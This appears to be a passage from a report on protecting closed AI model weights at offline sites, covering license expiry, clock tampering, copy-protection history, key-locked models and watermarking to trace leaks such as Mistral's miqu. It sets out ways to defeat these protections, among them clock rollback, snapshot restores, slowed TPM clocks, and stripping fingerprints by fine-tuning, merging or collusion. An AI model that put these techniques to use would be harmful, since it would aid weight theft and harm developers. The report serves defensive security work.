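### Azure's disconnected AI containers

Microsoft already licenses AI models this way to customers with no internet connection. The models do fairly narrow jobs, such as transcribing speech, translating text and reading invoices, and all of them run on ordinary processors. They are a useful example of licensing, but not of protecting a frontier model.

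Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* describes how a customer gets started:

1. The customer applies for access. Microsoft accepts only strategic customers or partners that have a good reason to work offline, and decides within ten business days.
2. The customer buys a one-year plan and pays the full price immediately.
3. An administrator downloads the container to a connected machine and starts it once with the setting "DownloadLicense=True". The container fetches a license file with an expiration date inside.
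4. Somebody moves the container and the license file to the isolated machine. Every later start needs the license file and a folder for usage records.

The license file is also a decryption key. Microsoft encrypts certain files in each container, and if it changes them in a new version, the old license may fail to start that version, so it advises customers to fetch a new license whenever they update. Microsoft doesn't specify in its documentation whether the encrypted files include the model's weights. A developer of closed models could use the same technique to limit each license to versions it has approved, and could refuse to renew a license until the customer installs its security fixes.

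Under Microsoft's product terms, a container stops operating at the end of the term unless the customer has renewed. Trial licenses last a month and can be renewed up to twice. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Ghosh (2024) asked Microsoft's support forum for help on Friday, February 9, because a customer testing Chinese speech recognition on an air-gapped system had seen a warning that its license would expire that Sunday. A Microsoft employee replied within two hours that the customer could buy an annual license or switch to a connected container. A site that can't connect can't use the second option, and a weekend leaves little time to get a purchase approved and carry in the license file.

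The container writes its usage records to a folder on the customer's disk, and a program on site can query it for a monthly total. The terms require the customer to buy enough units in advance to cover all its containers together. Microsoft seems to rely mainly on the customer's honesty, since an administrator could presumably delete the records. That is probably acceptable for customers it has chosen individually.

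Isolated customers also get more time between checks. Microsoft requires users of Azure Local, its software for running cloud services on a customer's own servers, to connect at least once every 30 days. The disconnected version has a one-year license instead, and Microsoft reserves the right to audit how many processor cores the customer is using.

### Nvidia's offline license server

Nvidia puts a license server in the customer's building, which suits a customer with many machines. Nvidia's *License Server Overview* lists AI Enterprise, the company's commercial AI software, among the products the server covers. An administrator downloads a file of licenses from Nvidia's website and uploads it to the local server by hand. Each machine then borrows a license from the server when it starts and returns it when finished. Nvidia also offers a file tied to a single machine, for computers that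 can't reach even a local server.

The license server's file is valid for three years from the day the customer downloads it. The customer can run up to nine license servers so that another takes over if the active one fails, but this doesn't help if the file expires.

The network equipment company F5 is much stricter. Under its *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* instructions, the customer carries a usage report to a connected computer every 30 days, submits it, and carries back a new license file. This gives F5 a regular count of what the customer uses, though the count still comes from a machine the customer controls.

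Nvidia's license server also shows how security checks can lock out honest users. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026), a machine can't get a license if its clock differs from the server's by more than ten minutes. Nvidia added this check to stop people from turning the clock back, but it commonly blocks users whose computers haven't adjusted to daylight saving time. Nvidia lists the issue as "Not a bug". Because the check compares the two clocks, a customer who turned both back together would still pass it.

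Missing certificates, rather than a clock problem, can also cause an outage. Nvidia's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs* explains that air-gapped Windows machines may lack the root certificates needed to verify Nvidia's software, because these usually arrive with Windows updates. The machine then fails to get a license even though the customer has paid for one.

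### Telling the date on an isolated machine

An isolated machine gets the date from its own clock, which its administrator can set. Keygen warns that "No offline-only solution will be 100% effective." In Revenera's *How does flex check backdating the computer in Trusted Storage*, a software company reports that when its testers turned a computer's clock back two months, the time remaining on a trial license rose from 47 days to about 107.

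The usual defense is to save the latest time the software has recorded and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier one. Revenera allows a difference of 24 hours by default, as does the system described in Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock*, which does so to accommodate users in different time zones. Unless there are other checks, a customer could restart the machine every day and set its clock back 23 hours. The clock would then advance by only one hour a day, and a 30-day license would last almost two years.

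Restoring a snapshot can also roll back the saved time. A snapshot is a stored copy of a disk or virtual machine, which administrators routinely make as a backup. Thales's software-only version keeps the saved time on the customer's hard drive, so if the customer restores last month's snapshot and sets the clock to last month, the two times may match. The saved time has to be stored where restoring a snapshot can't change it, normally on a separate chip or device.

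Thales sells hardware keys with a battery-powered clock that the computer's date setting doesn't affect. When the battery runs out, the key stops accepting time-based licenses, and an honest customer loses access. The vendor can prevent this by letting the key fall back to the saved time, but that gives a dishonest customer a reason to drain the battery.

Many servers already have a clock in their Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The code in TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), the industry specification for these chips, rejects attempts to set the clock back. But the clock runs only while the chip has power, according to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*, so unplugging the server pauses the license. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker can also configure a TPM to run up to 32.5% too slow. At that rate, a 90-day license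 would last 133 days.

The processors in a sealed appliance offer better protection against clock tampering, but they only measure how much time has passed since the machine started. On machines with Intel's TDX, the protected program gets an error if the host shifts the clock, and AMD's equivalent gives each virtual machine a counter that rises steadily whatever the host does. After a restart, the loader still needs to get the date from somewhere else. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, finds that the timing services developers have built for TEEs also lack a secure way to synchronize with an outside clock.

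A TPM also counts its restarts, and this count never falls unless the chip is cleared. If the loader stores the count with its other records, a restored snapshot will contain a lower number than the chip does, and the loader can refuse to run. But the counter measures restarts rather than days, so it doesn't track time on a server that runs for six months without restarting. The loader also can't distinguish a cheat from a hospital that restored a backup after a disk failed, and the hospital would need a new token, possibly at a critical time. Because clearing the TPM resets its clock and counter, the developer should use the same chip to protect the decryption key, so that clearing the chip also destroys the key.

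**Signed time.** Each token includes a date signed by the developer, so the loader can reject a clock set to an earlier date. The customer can't set the clock back to before the current term, but can still set it back to the start of the term and use the term again. A regular supply of signed dates would be better, but it has to come from outside the isolated network. CodeMeter, a rival to Thales's keys, gets its certified time from an internet server. Rockwell Automation's *Change the default CodeMeter configuration* recommends changing the setting on isolated computers because the attempts to connect slow them down.

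Researchers have tried making a group of protected machines check one another's clocks. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, found that in one such system a single compromised machine could push the others' clocks arbitrarily far into the future. In a licensing system, this would make every license checked against those clocks expire. Their improved version, TriHaRd, resists this attack as long as attackers control fewer than half of the machines, and it consults an outside time server. An air-gapped site has no outside server, and the customer, who may be the attacker, controls all of the machines.

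**Usage limits.** A token can expire after a fixed number of queries instead of on a date. Go.AI's average customer sends 62,500 queries a day, so a token meant to last 90 days would allow about 5.6 million. A query limit also caps how many answers a thief could collect to train an imitation model, which an expiry date doesn't do. But a thief who sent few queries could keep using the machine for years, and a hospital could run out during an epidemic. The count, like the date, needs protection against someone restoring an earlier snapshot.

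The best available approach is probably a tamper-resistant device that contains a battery-backed clock and a counter, combined with a newly signed date in every renewal. A determined owner might still defeat it, but changing the date in a settings menu wouldn't be enough.

### How long a license should last

Suppose a thief takes a sealed appliance, and whatever it needs to restart, at a random moment in a license term of *T* days. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T* days, so the appliance runs for *T*/2 more days on average. An insider who can choose the moment will take it just after a renewal and get nearly the full term.

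Short terms therefore limit the damage from theft, but each renewal is another chance for something to go wrong. A courier may be late, an invoice may be stuck in accounts, or somebody may bring the wrong file. The table illustrates how the risk grows if 1% of a hospital's renewals fail and cause an outage, though that figure is only a guess.

| License term | Average running time after theft | Renewals per year | Chance of at least one outage per year |
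|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 12.2 | 11.5% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 4.1 | 4.0% |
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 1 | 1.0% |

A developer with 100 such hospitals should expect about twelve failed renewals a year with 30-day licenses and one with annual licenses. The difference may be smaller in practice, because staff who renew a license every month get good at it, while the person who handled last year's annual renewal may have left.

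The harm an outage does depends on how the hospital uses the model. Doctors who use it to draft notes can go back to typing. But if it picks out urgent scans, the radiologists may have rearranged their work around it, and a license that expires on a Saturday night could delay a diagnosis. The developer would get the blame, and deserve it, because its own rule stopped a working system.

By this measure, existing license terms mostly favor the customer. Microsoft's one-year term gives a thief about six months of use on average, and Nvidia's three-year license file gives about eighteen. These terms are reasonable for products that aren't especially attractive to thieves, but they look too long for a frontier model, because six months is much of the time that the model is worth stealing.

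### Grace periods and emergency keys

The simplest way to prevent outages is to renew early. If a hospital gets a new 90-day token every 60 days, it has 30 days to fix any problem with the renewal before the old token expires. But a stolen machine will then keep working for 30 to 90 days, or 60 on average, compared with an average of 45 if the hospital renewed only at expiry. In general, if a token lasts *T* days and the customer replaces it every *R* days, a thief can use the machine for *T* − *R*/2 days on average.

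A grace period lets the model keep running after the license expires. mcpgw's *License JWT claims*, the documentation of a small gateway program, shows a sample token with a 30-day term and a field for 30 grace days. If the field does what its name suggests, a thief gets 45 days of use on average rather than 15. The program can't revoke a license remotely and relies on short terms instead, so a grace period this long undoes much of their benefit.

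Customers also learn to treat a grace period as part of the license. To discourage this, the appliance could show increasingly prominent warnings to the hospital's managers as well as the technician who handles renewals, starting well before the license expires. The appliance shouldn't slow down or give worse answers, because a doctor may not notice that the model has become less reliable.

An emergency key exposes the developer to less risk. A hospital keeps a token in a sealed envelope in its safe, and the token works once, on one machine, for seven days. The appliance records its use, and the developer supplies a replacement with the next renewal. A thief who steals the appliance gets the extra week only by stealing the token too. The loader has to store the record where restoring a snapshot can't erase it, or the customer could reuse the same token every week.

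Alternatively, the appliance could display a code that an employee reads to the developer over the phone, and the developer could read back a second code that extends the license by a few days. This needs no network link to the appliance and lets the developer ask what has happened. However, someone would have to be available to answer the phone at any hour, and some classified sites wouldn't allow the call.

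A 90-day token renewed every 60 days, with an emergency key kept in a safe, seems a sensible compromise for a hospital. A weapons laboratory, where bringing in any file is slow and theft of a whole server is very unlikely, could reasonably ask for a one-year token.

### What expiry can't stop

Expiry works well with honest customers, who will renew, pay and install updates to keep the model running. It also eventually disables a stolen appliance, provided the thief can't open it or tamper with its clock. It doesn't protect weights that someone has extracted in readable form, because the thief can run them indefinitely in an ordinary inference program that doesn't check for a token.

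Licensing the chips instead of the model could in principle limit the use of even an extracted copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that unlock an AI chip for a set amount of computation, after which it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another license. They are mainly meant to make chips less useful to thieves and smugglers, for example after export to a country where diversion is likely. Because the limit is on computation rather than time, the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argues that manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips through a firmware update, potentially within a year, if the chips can verify their firmware, prevent a return to older versions and store data securely. A thief with stolen weights would then need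 a license to run them on those chips, but could still use any chip without the restriction, including the many already sold.

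## What the record of software copy protection predicts

Software companies have tried since about 1980 to control copies of their programs on other people's computers. Some of their methods are early versions of the license token and the sealed appliance. Attackers eventually defeated most of them, but several lasted long enough to be worth using.

### Dongles and license managers

A dongle is a small device that must be plugged into a computer for a program to run. The program sends the dongle a number, the dongle transforms it using a secret stored inside, and the program stops if the reply is wrong. Dongles were popular with makers of engineering software because a program that sells for thousands of dollars easily covers the cost of the device.

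Crackers, the people who remove copy protection, rarely needed the dongle's secret, because they could edit the program to skip the check or record the dongle's replies and write software that imitated it. Manufacturers responded by encrypting parts of the program and making the dongle decrypt them. But the decrypted parts then sat in the computer's memory, where a cracker could copy them. The decrypted weights of a closed model on an ordinary GPU server can be copied from memory in the same way.

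License managers followed in the late 1980s. FlexLM, whose successor Revenera now sells, lends out licenses from a signed file, as Nvidia's license server does. Crackers found the signing secret inside the programs and used it to make their own license files. Later versions used public-key signatures, which don't require the signing secret to be in the programs, so crackers edited the programs instead.

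Nobody seems to have measured how long these protections typically lasted or how much revenue they saved. One court case shows that an expiry date does little once the protection is broken. MGE, a maker of backup power supplies, protected its repair software with dongles that had an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. After hackers published instructions for bypassing the dongles, anyone with a copy of the software could use it without limit. MGE ended up in court with General Electric, which had bought a rival maintenance company whose technicians used such copies.

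Dongles also annoyed honest customers, who lost or broke them. Autodesk added one to its drafting program AutoCAD in the mid-1980s and soon dropped it in the United States after complaints, while keeping it in many other countries. Autodesk's sales grew quickly both before and after the change, so the later growth doesn't prove the dongle was useless, but the company evidently thought it lost more business in America than it saved by using one.

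### DVDs and HDCP

Film studios had a problem closer to the AI developer's, because a film, like a model, is a file that works in any suitable player. From 1996 they encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS. Each disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of its key, and every licensed player had a secret key that decrypted one of them. If a player's secret key leaked, the studios could leave the copy it decrypted off future discs.

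CSS, the encryption on DVDs, went unbroken for about three years. In October 1999, a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two collaborators released a program that decrypted DVDs with a key taken from one badly protected software player. Within weeks, others found flaws in CSS that let them work out the other keys, so dropping the leaked key from new discs would not have restored the protection. There is no good estimate of what CSS was worth to the studios, but the break didn't ruin their business, since Americans bought more DVDs each year until the mid-2000s.

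HDCP, which Intel introduced in 2000, encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Its designers started with a secret table of numbers, *M*, with 40 rows and 40 columns. Each device has a public list of 40 ones and zeros (*a* for the player, *b* for the screen) and 40 secret numbers calculated from that list and the table. The two devices can then agree on a key without sending it:

- The player's secret numbers are *M* × *a*, and the screen's are *M* × *b*.
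- The player combines its secret numbers with *b*, and the screen combines its own with *a*.
- Both get the same result, because *M* is symmetric.

The calculation uses only addition and multiplication, so anyone who extracts the secret numbers from around 40 devices can solve for *M* with school algebra. Researchers pointed this out in 2001. In September 2010 somebody posted the whole table online, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. Anyone could then make valid keys for devices that had never existed, which made Intel's blacklist of compromised devices pointless.

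A developer that signs every customer's license tokens with one private key has a similar secret. If the key leaks, anyone can issue licenses until the developer replaces the matching public key on every appliance. Replacement will take longest at the air-gapped sites that depend most on tokens.

### Denuvo

Denuvo, made by an Austrian company of the same name, is the best-studied case. It ties a PC game to the buyer's hardware, contacts a server from time to time, and hides its checks by running parts of the game in a scrambled form that is hard to follow. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how its fortunes have changed:

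| Period | How long it held |
|---|---|
| 2014 launch | About a month |
| 2016 upgrade | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Crackers again released games on the day they went on sale |
| 2018 | Weeks or months per game, until a full crack in 2019 |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked, with apparently only two people working on them |
| From December 2025 | Hours, for some major releases |

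The economist William Volckmann estimated what this delay is worth. He studied 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022, and treated the date each was cracked as random because he found nothing about a game that predicted it. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he estimated sales from new user reviews and player counts, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

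According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), Volckmann found that a game cracked in its first week loses about 20% of its total revenue. The loss falls to 5% if the crack comes after six weeks, and to almost nothing after twelve. The exact percentages depend on how well reviews track sales, but such a steep decline in losses is believable because games sell best, and at the highest price, when they are new.

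Denuvo usually lasted long enough to prevent most of the revenue loss. Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* reports from the same study that a quarter of the games were cracked within about seven weeks, half within five months and three quarters within just over a year. If the first quarter lost at most 20% of revenue and the rest lost very little, the average loss was around 5% or less. Without protection it would have been about 20%, so Denuvo saved roughly 15% of revenue. TechSpot gives the same figure from Volckmann's calculations.

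That calculation no longer holds in 2026. In December 2025 a group called MKDev showed how a hypervisor, a layer of software running beneath Windows, could intercept Denuvo's checks and return false answers. Pirates used the method to release *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its launch. By April, HotHardware had relayed reports that every single-player game Denuvo had protected, except virtual-reality titles, could be cracked or bypassed. Users have to switch off important Windows security features for the bypass to work, which presumably leads some of them to buy the game instead.

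A cracker known as voices38 also removes Denuvo the older way, by editing the game, which doesn't require users to weaken their computers' security. Denuvo sued voices38 in a US court in September over 26 games. Van der Sar notes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the list was out of date when Denuvo filed it, because more cracks had already appeared.

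The lawsuit has had mixed results. Tagliaferri (2026) reports in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* that one group making bypasses shut down after the lawsuit. But nobody has identified voices38. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *Denuvo versus voices38* that Reddit refused to provide information, that Discord and the game store Steam had nothing useful, and that Denuvo has asked the court to let it keep looking until March 15.

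Some publishers treat copy protection as temporary. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reports that the publisher of a major game removed Denuvo two months after launch.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program that security testers use to imitate hackers and find weak points in their clients' networks by breaking into them. Its owner, Fortra, screens buyers because the program can do damage. Criminals still got it, mostly as cracked copies of older versions, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that state-backed hackers used cracked copies too.

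Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, but the main campaign against illegal copies began only in 2023. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes the campaign as a joint technical and legal effort with Fortra and a health-sector security group. CyberMaterial (2025) credits the police agency Europol with taking down nearly 600 targets. In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies "in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) attributes much of the faster removal to automated notices, which ask hosting companies to shut down the servers running illegal copies.

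The 80% figure is Fortra's own count and covers only copies that somebody has found. Some criminals may have moved to other tools. Even so, the figure is the most encouraging one in this history because it shows that enforcement can work years after the technical protection has failed.

A stolen model would be harder to find than a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike. Hackers use Cobalt Strike to control infected computers over the internet, so their servers have to be reachable, and investigators can scan for them. A thief can run a model on an isolated network, where those scans can't reach it.

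### What the records have in common

In all four cases, protection delayed cracking, by anywhere from hours to about a decade. The delay depended on how many capable people were trying to break the protection as well as on the engineering. Denuvo's success between 2020 and 2025 owed a lot to how few people with the necessary skill were willing to crack it for free.

One person's success in breaking copy protection also served everyone else. The secret from a single DVD player led to a program that unlocked every DVD, and one cracked copy of Cobalt Strike could supply any number of criminals. If people can copy a file freely, its protection fails as soon as one person breaks it, though vendors tend to judge protection by how many customers can break it.

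Business customers nevertheless keep paying for software that they could get free. A company that uses a cracked engineering program can't call the vendor for help, misses updates, may install malware, and risks a lawsuit if an employee reports it. The law probably does more than copy protection to keep companies paying. The Business Software Alliance, an industry lobby, estimated that 15% of the software installed on American PCs in 2017 was unlicensed, compared with 66% in China. Copy protection was mostly the same in both countries, so it is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. However, incomes differed as well as enforcement, and the lobby has reason to make piracy look bad.

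A bank that licenses a closed model is in much the same position as an engineering firm. It wants support and, even more, next year's model. A fairly simple license check should be enough to make most such customers comply. Volckmann's 20% figure is a poor guide to them because it comes from individual gamers who had little to fear from piracy.

### How weights differ from software

A license check could be easier to remove from a model than from a game. Denuvo hides its checks among the game's instructions, and a cracker may need months to find them all. Weights contain no instructions, so the check has to go in the software that loads them, which a thief who can read the weights can discard.

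Model weights can have much stronger protection than Denuvo gives games. Denuvo runs on a PC whose owner controls everything beneath it, and the hypervisor bypass exploits that control. A TEE gives the hypervisor access only to encrypted weights, so the same bypass shouldn't work on a sealed appliance, although a physical attack still might.

Game consoles are a closer comparison, because their makers also sell sealed hardware to the people they want to keep out. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006, and its copy protection held for about four years. Hackers then found that Sony had reused the same number when signing software, instead of generating a new random one each time. This let them calculate Sony's private key and sign programs that the console accepted as genuine, which defeated the whole system without requiring the hardware to fail.

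The attackers are different too. Game crackers work mostly for reputation, while a government can pay a team to steal a model and has no reason to publish it. Keeping the model secret protects the developer's sales, because the stolen copy doesn't reach paying customers, but the developer may never learn of the theft.

The cost of hardware limits ordinary piracy of AI models. A pirated game runs on a computer the player already owns, whereas a model with 2 TB of weights won't fit in the memory of a server with eight H200 GPUs, which have about 1.1 TB between them. Few individuals could run a stolen copy. A criminal service could run it for them over the internet, but it would be visible, and Fortra's method of sending notices to hosting companies might work against it. Hardware is less of an obstacle for governments and large companies, which already have it.

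Models also lose value quickly, which makes delay worth more. Suppose a model's monthly value to a thief falls steadily to zero over *L* months, and the protection holds for *d* months. The share of the value left to steal is then (1 − *d*/*L*)². For a model with a useful life of twelve months:

- One month of protection leaves 84%.
- Five months, the median for Denuvo in Volckmann's sample, leaves 34%.
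- Nine months leaves 6%.

A straight-line decline is a guess, and it describes only commercial value. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better one is released.

### Models that work only with a key

Researchers have tried to build copy protection into the weights themselves, so that a stolen copy is useless without a secret key or a particular chip. If this worked, weights would no longer be easy to move into other software.

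*LLA* (2025) proposes such a lock for models that generate text or images. After a model is trained, the method adds steps that shuffle the numbers passing through it in an order set by the key, and adjusts the weights to match. A chip with the right key built in produces the correct order, while a wrong key badly degrades the output. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a small image classifier to work only when a signal from one device accompanies the picture. On a test with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%, the classifier was right 94% of the time with the signal and 6% without it.

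A thief's obvious response is to retrain the model until it works without the key. Recent results on this are promising but narrow:

- *Authority Backdoor* reports that an attack adapted to its defense recovered only 9% accuracy, no better than guessing.
- *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) argues mathematically that its lock should survive fine-tuning (light retraining) that changes the weights only slightly. A determined thief could change them more.
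- *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) finds that fine-tuning weakens earlier locks. Its own version stays near random accuracy without the key, but it leaves large language models to future work.

These tests use image models that a thief could train from scratch cheaply, so they don't show whether a lock would protect a frontier model. Retraining a stolen frontier model only has to cost less than the original training, and a thief might find even $10 million worth paying.

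*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) did test language models, including the open-weight Qwen3, but its purpose was to make fine-tuning require more computing resources. The method restructures a model to do this while keeping ordinary use about as fast. Anyone can still copy and run the restructured model. The method might slow a thief who wanted to remove a closed model's safety training, but it would also slow a customer who wanted to adapt the model to its own work.

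The key also has to stay secret from the person holding the machine. *SpanKey* (2026) reports 99% accuracy with the right key and 1% for an attacker who has the weights and simply runs them without the key. That attacker doesn't know where or how the calculation uses the key, but a customer could probably find out by studying the loader. *Staining and locking* acknowledges that a leaked key ends the protection.

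Hiding the key in a chip may not be enough either. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* describes an attack on an earlier hardware-locked design called HPNN. Without reading the chip, the attackers recovered information about the key from the locked weights, the architecture and the model's output scores for their queries. A customer with an on-premises appliance can send as many queries as its license allows.

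## Marking each customer's copy so a leak can be traced

When the protections on a model fail, the developer may still be able to find out whose copy leaked. Mistral had reason to do so in January 2024, when a customer's copy of one of its closed language models became public. This is the clearest known case of such a leak.

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, around January 28. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on the message board 4chan. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good. It came close to GPT-4 on one test, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most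 early tests.

People guessed miqu's origin without reading any hidden mark. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, meaning the layout in which software passes a user's message to the model. Maxime Labonne, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

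Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get the files removed. Mensch only commented that the poster "might consider attribution". In *Ethical issue(s)*, another user asked for the files to be removed, and others replied that they would share the model by torrent or upload it again themselves. The page was still open on February 26, when a user started the discussion *You know what you have to do* (distantquant, 2024). One user converted the model back to a less compressed format, and *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a larger model made by stacking three overlapping blocks of the leaked model's layers.

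Mensch didn't explain whether the watermark identified the leaker. Mistral may have read it from the file, the customer may have admitted the leak, or Mistral may have had so few early customers that it could ask them. It also isn't public whether each customer had a different watermark. If they all had the same one, it could show only that the model was Mistral's. What happened to the employee and the customer is also unknown.

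### Reading the file and asking the model

A developer can mark a copy by making small changes to its weights and later detect them by inspecting the file. It can also train the copy to give planned answers to secret prompts, then test a suspect model with those prompts.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents a mark that works both ways. It suits models that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. The developer trains a bank of 64 small weight changes, with four alternatives for each of 16 positions. Each customer's code specifies one alternative at each position, and the developer adds those 16 changes to that customer's copy. This allows 4¹⁶ codes, or about 4.3 billion.

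To read the code from a leaked file, the developer subtracts the original weights and calculates how much of each of the 64 changes is in the difference. In an untouched copy, the 16 changes made to that copy measured above 0.9998 and the other 48 about 0.0001. The developer can also read the code using a secret trigger for each position, which steers the router toward a particular expert and slightly alters the model's choice of words. Liu and colleagues recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 tests, using 128 questions per copy and only the text of the answers.

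Secret prompts can mark a model without any special architecture. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that look like ordinary text and paired each with a sensible but unlikely answer. In an invented example, the prompt asks for the best plant for a shady balcony and the answer is "rhubarb". They trained the model on these pairs while repeatedly pulling its weights back toward the original so that it didn't change in other ways. They fitted 24,576 pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without much loss of quality, whereas earlier methods could fit a few hundred at most.

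Marking a model can still make it slightly worse. Liu and colleagues' marked models kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on average, a loss they call negligible. But one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, and a customer paying for the best available model might well notice that drop.

### From delivery to accusation

The developer has to add the mark before encrypting the weights, so each customer needs a separate file. Marking can be quick. Liu and colleagues spent 1.3 to 2.1 hours training a bank of changes for each of two small models. Each new copy then took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds to make on a desktop computer. With a 2 TB model, encrypting and shipping a different file to every customer would probably take more work than marking the files.

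The developer then records in a register which customer received the mark, in which version and on what date. The register, the unmarked original and the prompts all have to stay secret, because anyone who had all three could make a copy that appears to come from any customer in the register.

If a suspect model runs behind someone else's online service, the developer can only query it. In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) suggest querying the model first and using the result to demand access to the weights, where the mark can be read more reliably. They also stop querying as soon as the evidence is strong enough, because the operator can record the queries. Nasery and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that a secret prompt is useless after a single test.

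An unmarked model will sometimes give a planned answer by chance, so the developer has to decide how many matches justify an accusation. Suppose it picks each planned answer at random from *k* candidates and asks *M* questions. Nasery and colleagues show that the chance of a false match, with more than *m* planned answers, is at most

exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²).

With three candidates and a threshold of 60%, the number of questions makes an enormous difference:

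- With 10 questions and a threshold of 6, the limit is 24%.
- With 100 questions and a threshold of 60, it is about 1 in 1.5 million.

A developer with 1,000 customers might check a suspect model against 1,000 different sets of prompts, which raises the chance of a false match to as much as about 1 in 1,500. That may be good enough to open an investigation, but it is uncomfortably high for accusing a bank, so the developer should ask the model more questions.

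These figures assume an honest developer. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) showed that a dishonest seller of digital content could frame a customer by altering its own secret records after a leak. In their simulation, changing 20–30% of the secret values was enough to make innocent buyers look guiltier than the real culprits had. In their remedy, the buyer draws its own mark without the seller seeing all of it. A simpler precaution would be to deposit a sealed copy of the register with a third party before delivery.

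### Whether the marks survive

A leaked model rarely stays unchanged, as the miqu case shows. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the changes researchers usually test: fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (removing parts of the model) and merging with another model.

**Fine-tuning.** Nasery and colleagues embedded 1,024 secret prompts in a model, and 77% still worked after they fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions. With 8,192 prompts, over 60% did. In an older design that used ordinary English prompts and random answers, only 9% of 1,024 still worked. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of their code positions after fine-tuning, but they ran only 300 steps with two pieces of text in each, and a serious thief could do far more fine-tuning than that.

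Results for the same older methods can also conflict. *DNF* (2026) reports that a method called Instructional Fingerprinting kept all its marks after fine-tuning and held up well under merging. *KinGuard* (2026) found that what appears to be a version of the same method was unreliable after fine-tuning and that merging quickly erased its marks. The two papers used different training data and merged the marked models with different models, so a mark's survival may depend a good deal on what the thief does. Both papers report that another method, Chain&Hash, lost all its marks in fine-tuning.

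**Compression.** Quantization damages the marks less than pruning does. *FPEdit* (2025) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) both report that their marks survived quantization. After compressing the weights to four bits each, Liu and colleagues could still read every mark from the file, and at least 84% of the code positions by querying the model. When they removed a quarter of the experts in the marked layers, they could read only 69–77% of the positions from the router's choices, although they could still read all of them from the weights.

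Merging a marked model with an unmarked one, by averaging their weights, dilutes the mark. *FPEdit* found that fewer marks survive as the unmarked share grows, though *KinGuard* reports nearly 100% survival for its own marks. A thief also needs a closely related model to merge with. One was available for miqu because Mistral had started from the public Llama 2. The unmarked original of a model like Claude never leaves its developer, so the closest model a thief could find would be another customer's copy.

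A real thief would attack the marks harder than any of these tests did. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recently proposed query-based schemes, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful. A developer that can get hold of the leaked file should therefore inspect it as well as query the model.

### When customers compare copies

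Two customers with differently marked copies of the same model can compare the files. If the copies are otherwise identical, every difference comes from the marks. The customers can then average the two files or combine parts of each. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that colluders could easily defeat existing marking methods for image generators this way, producing a model whose mark didn't reliably match any of theirs. *BlackCATT* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that several organizations train together.

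Traitor tracing is the study of codes that identify at least one colluder even after customers compare their copies to find the marks. It assumes that colluders can't see a mark where their copies agree, so if every colluder has a 1 at some position, the copy they make together will also have a 1 there. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) call this the marking assumption in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*.

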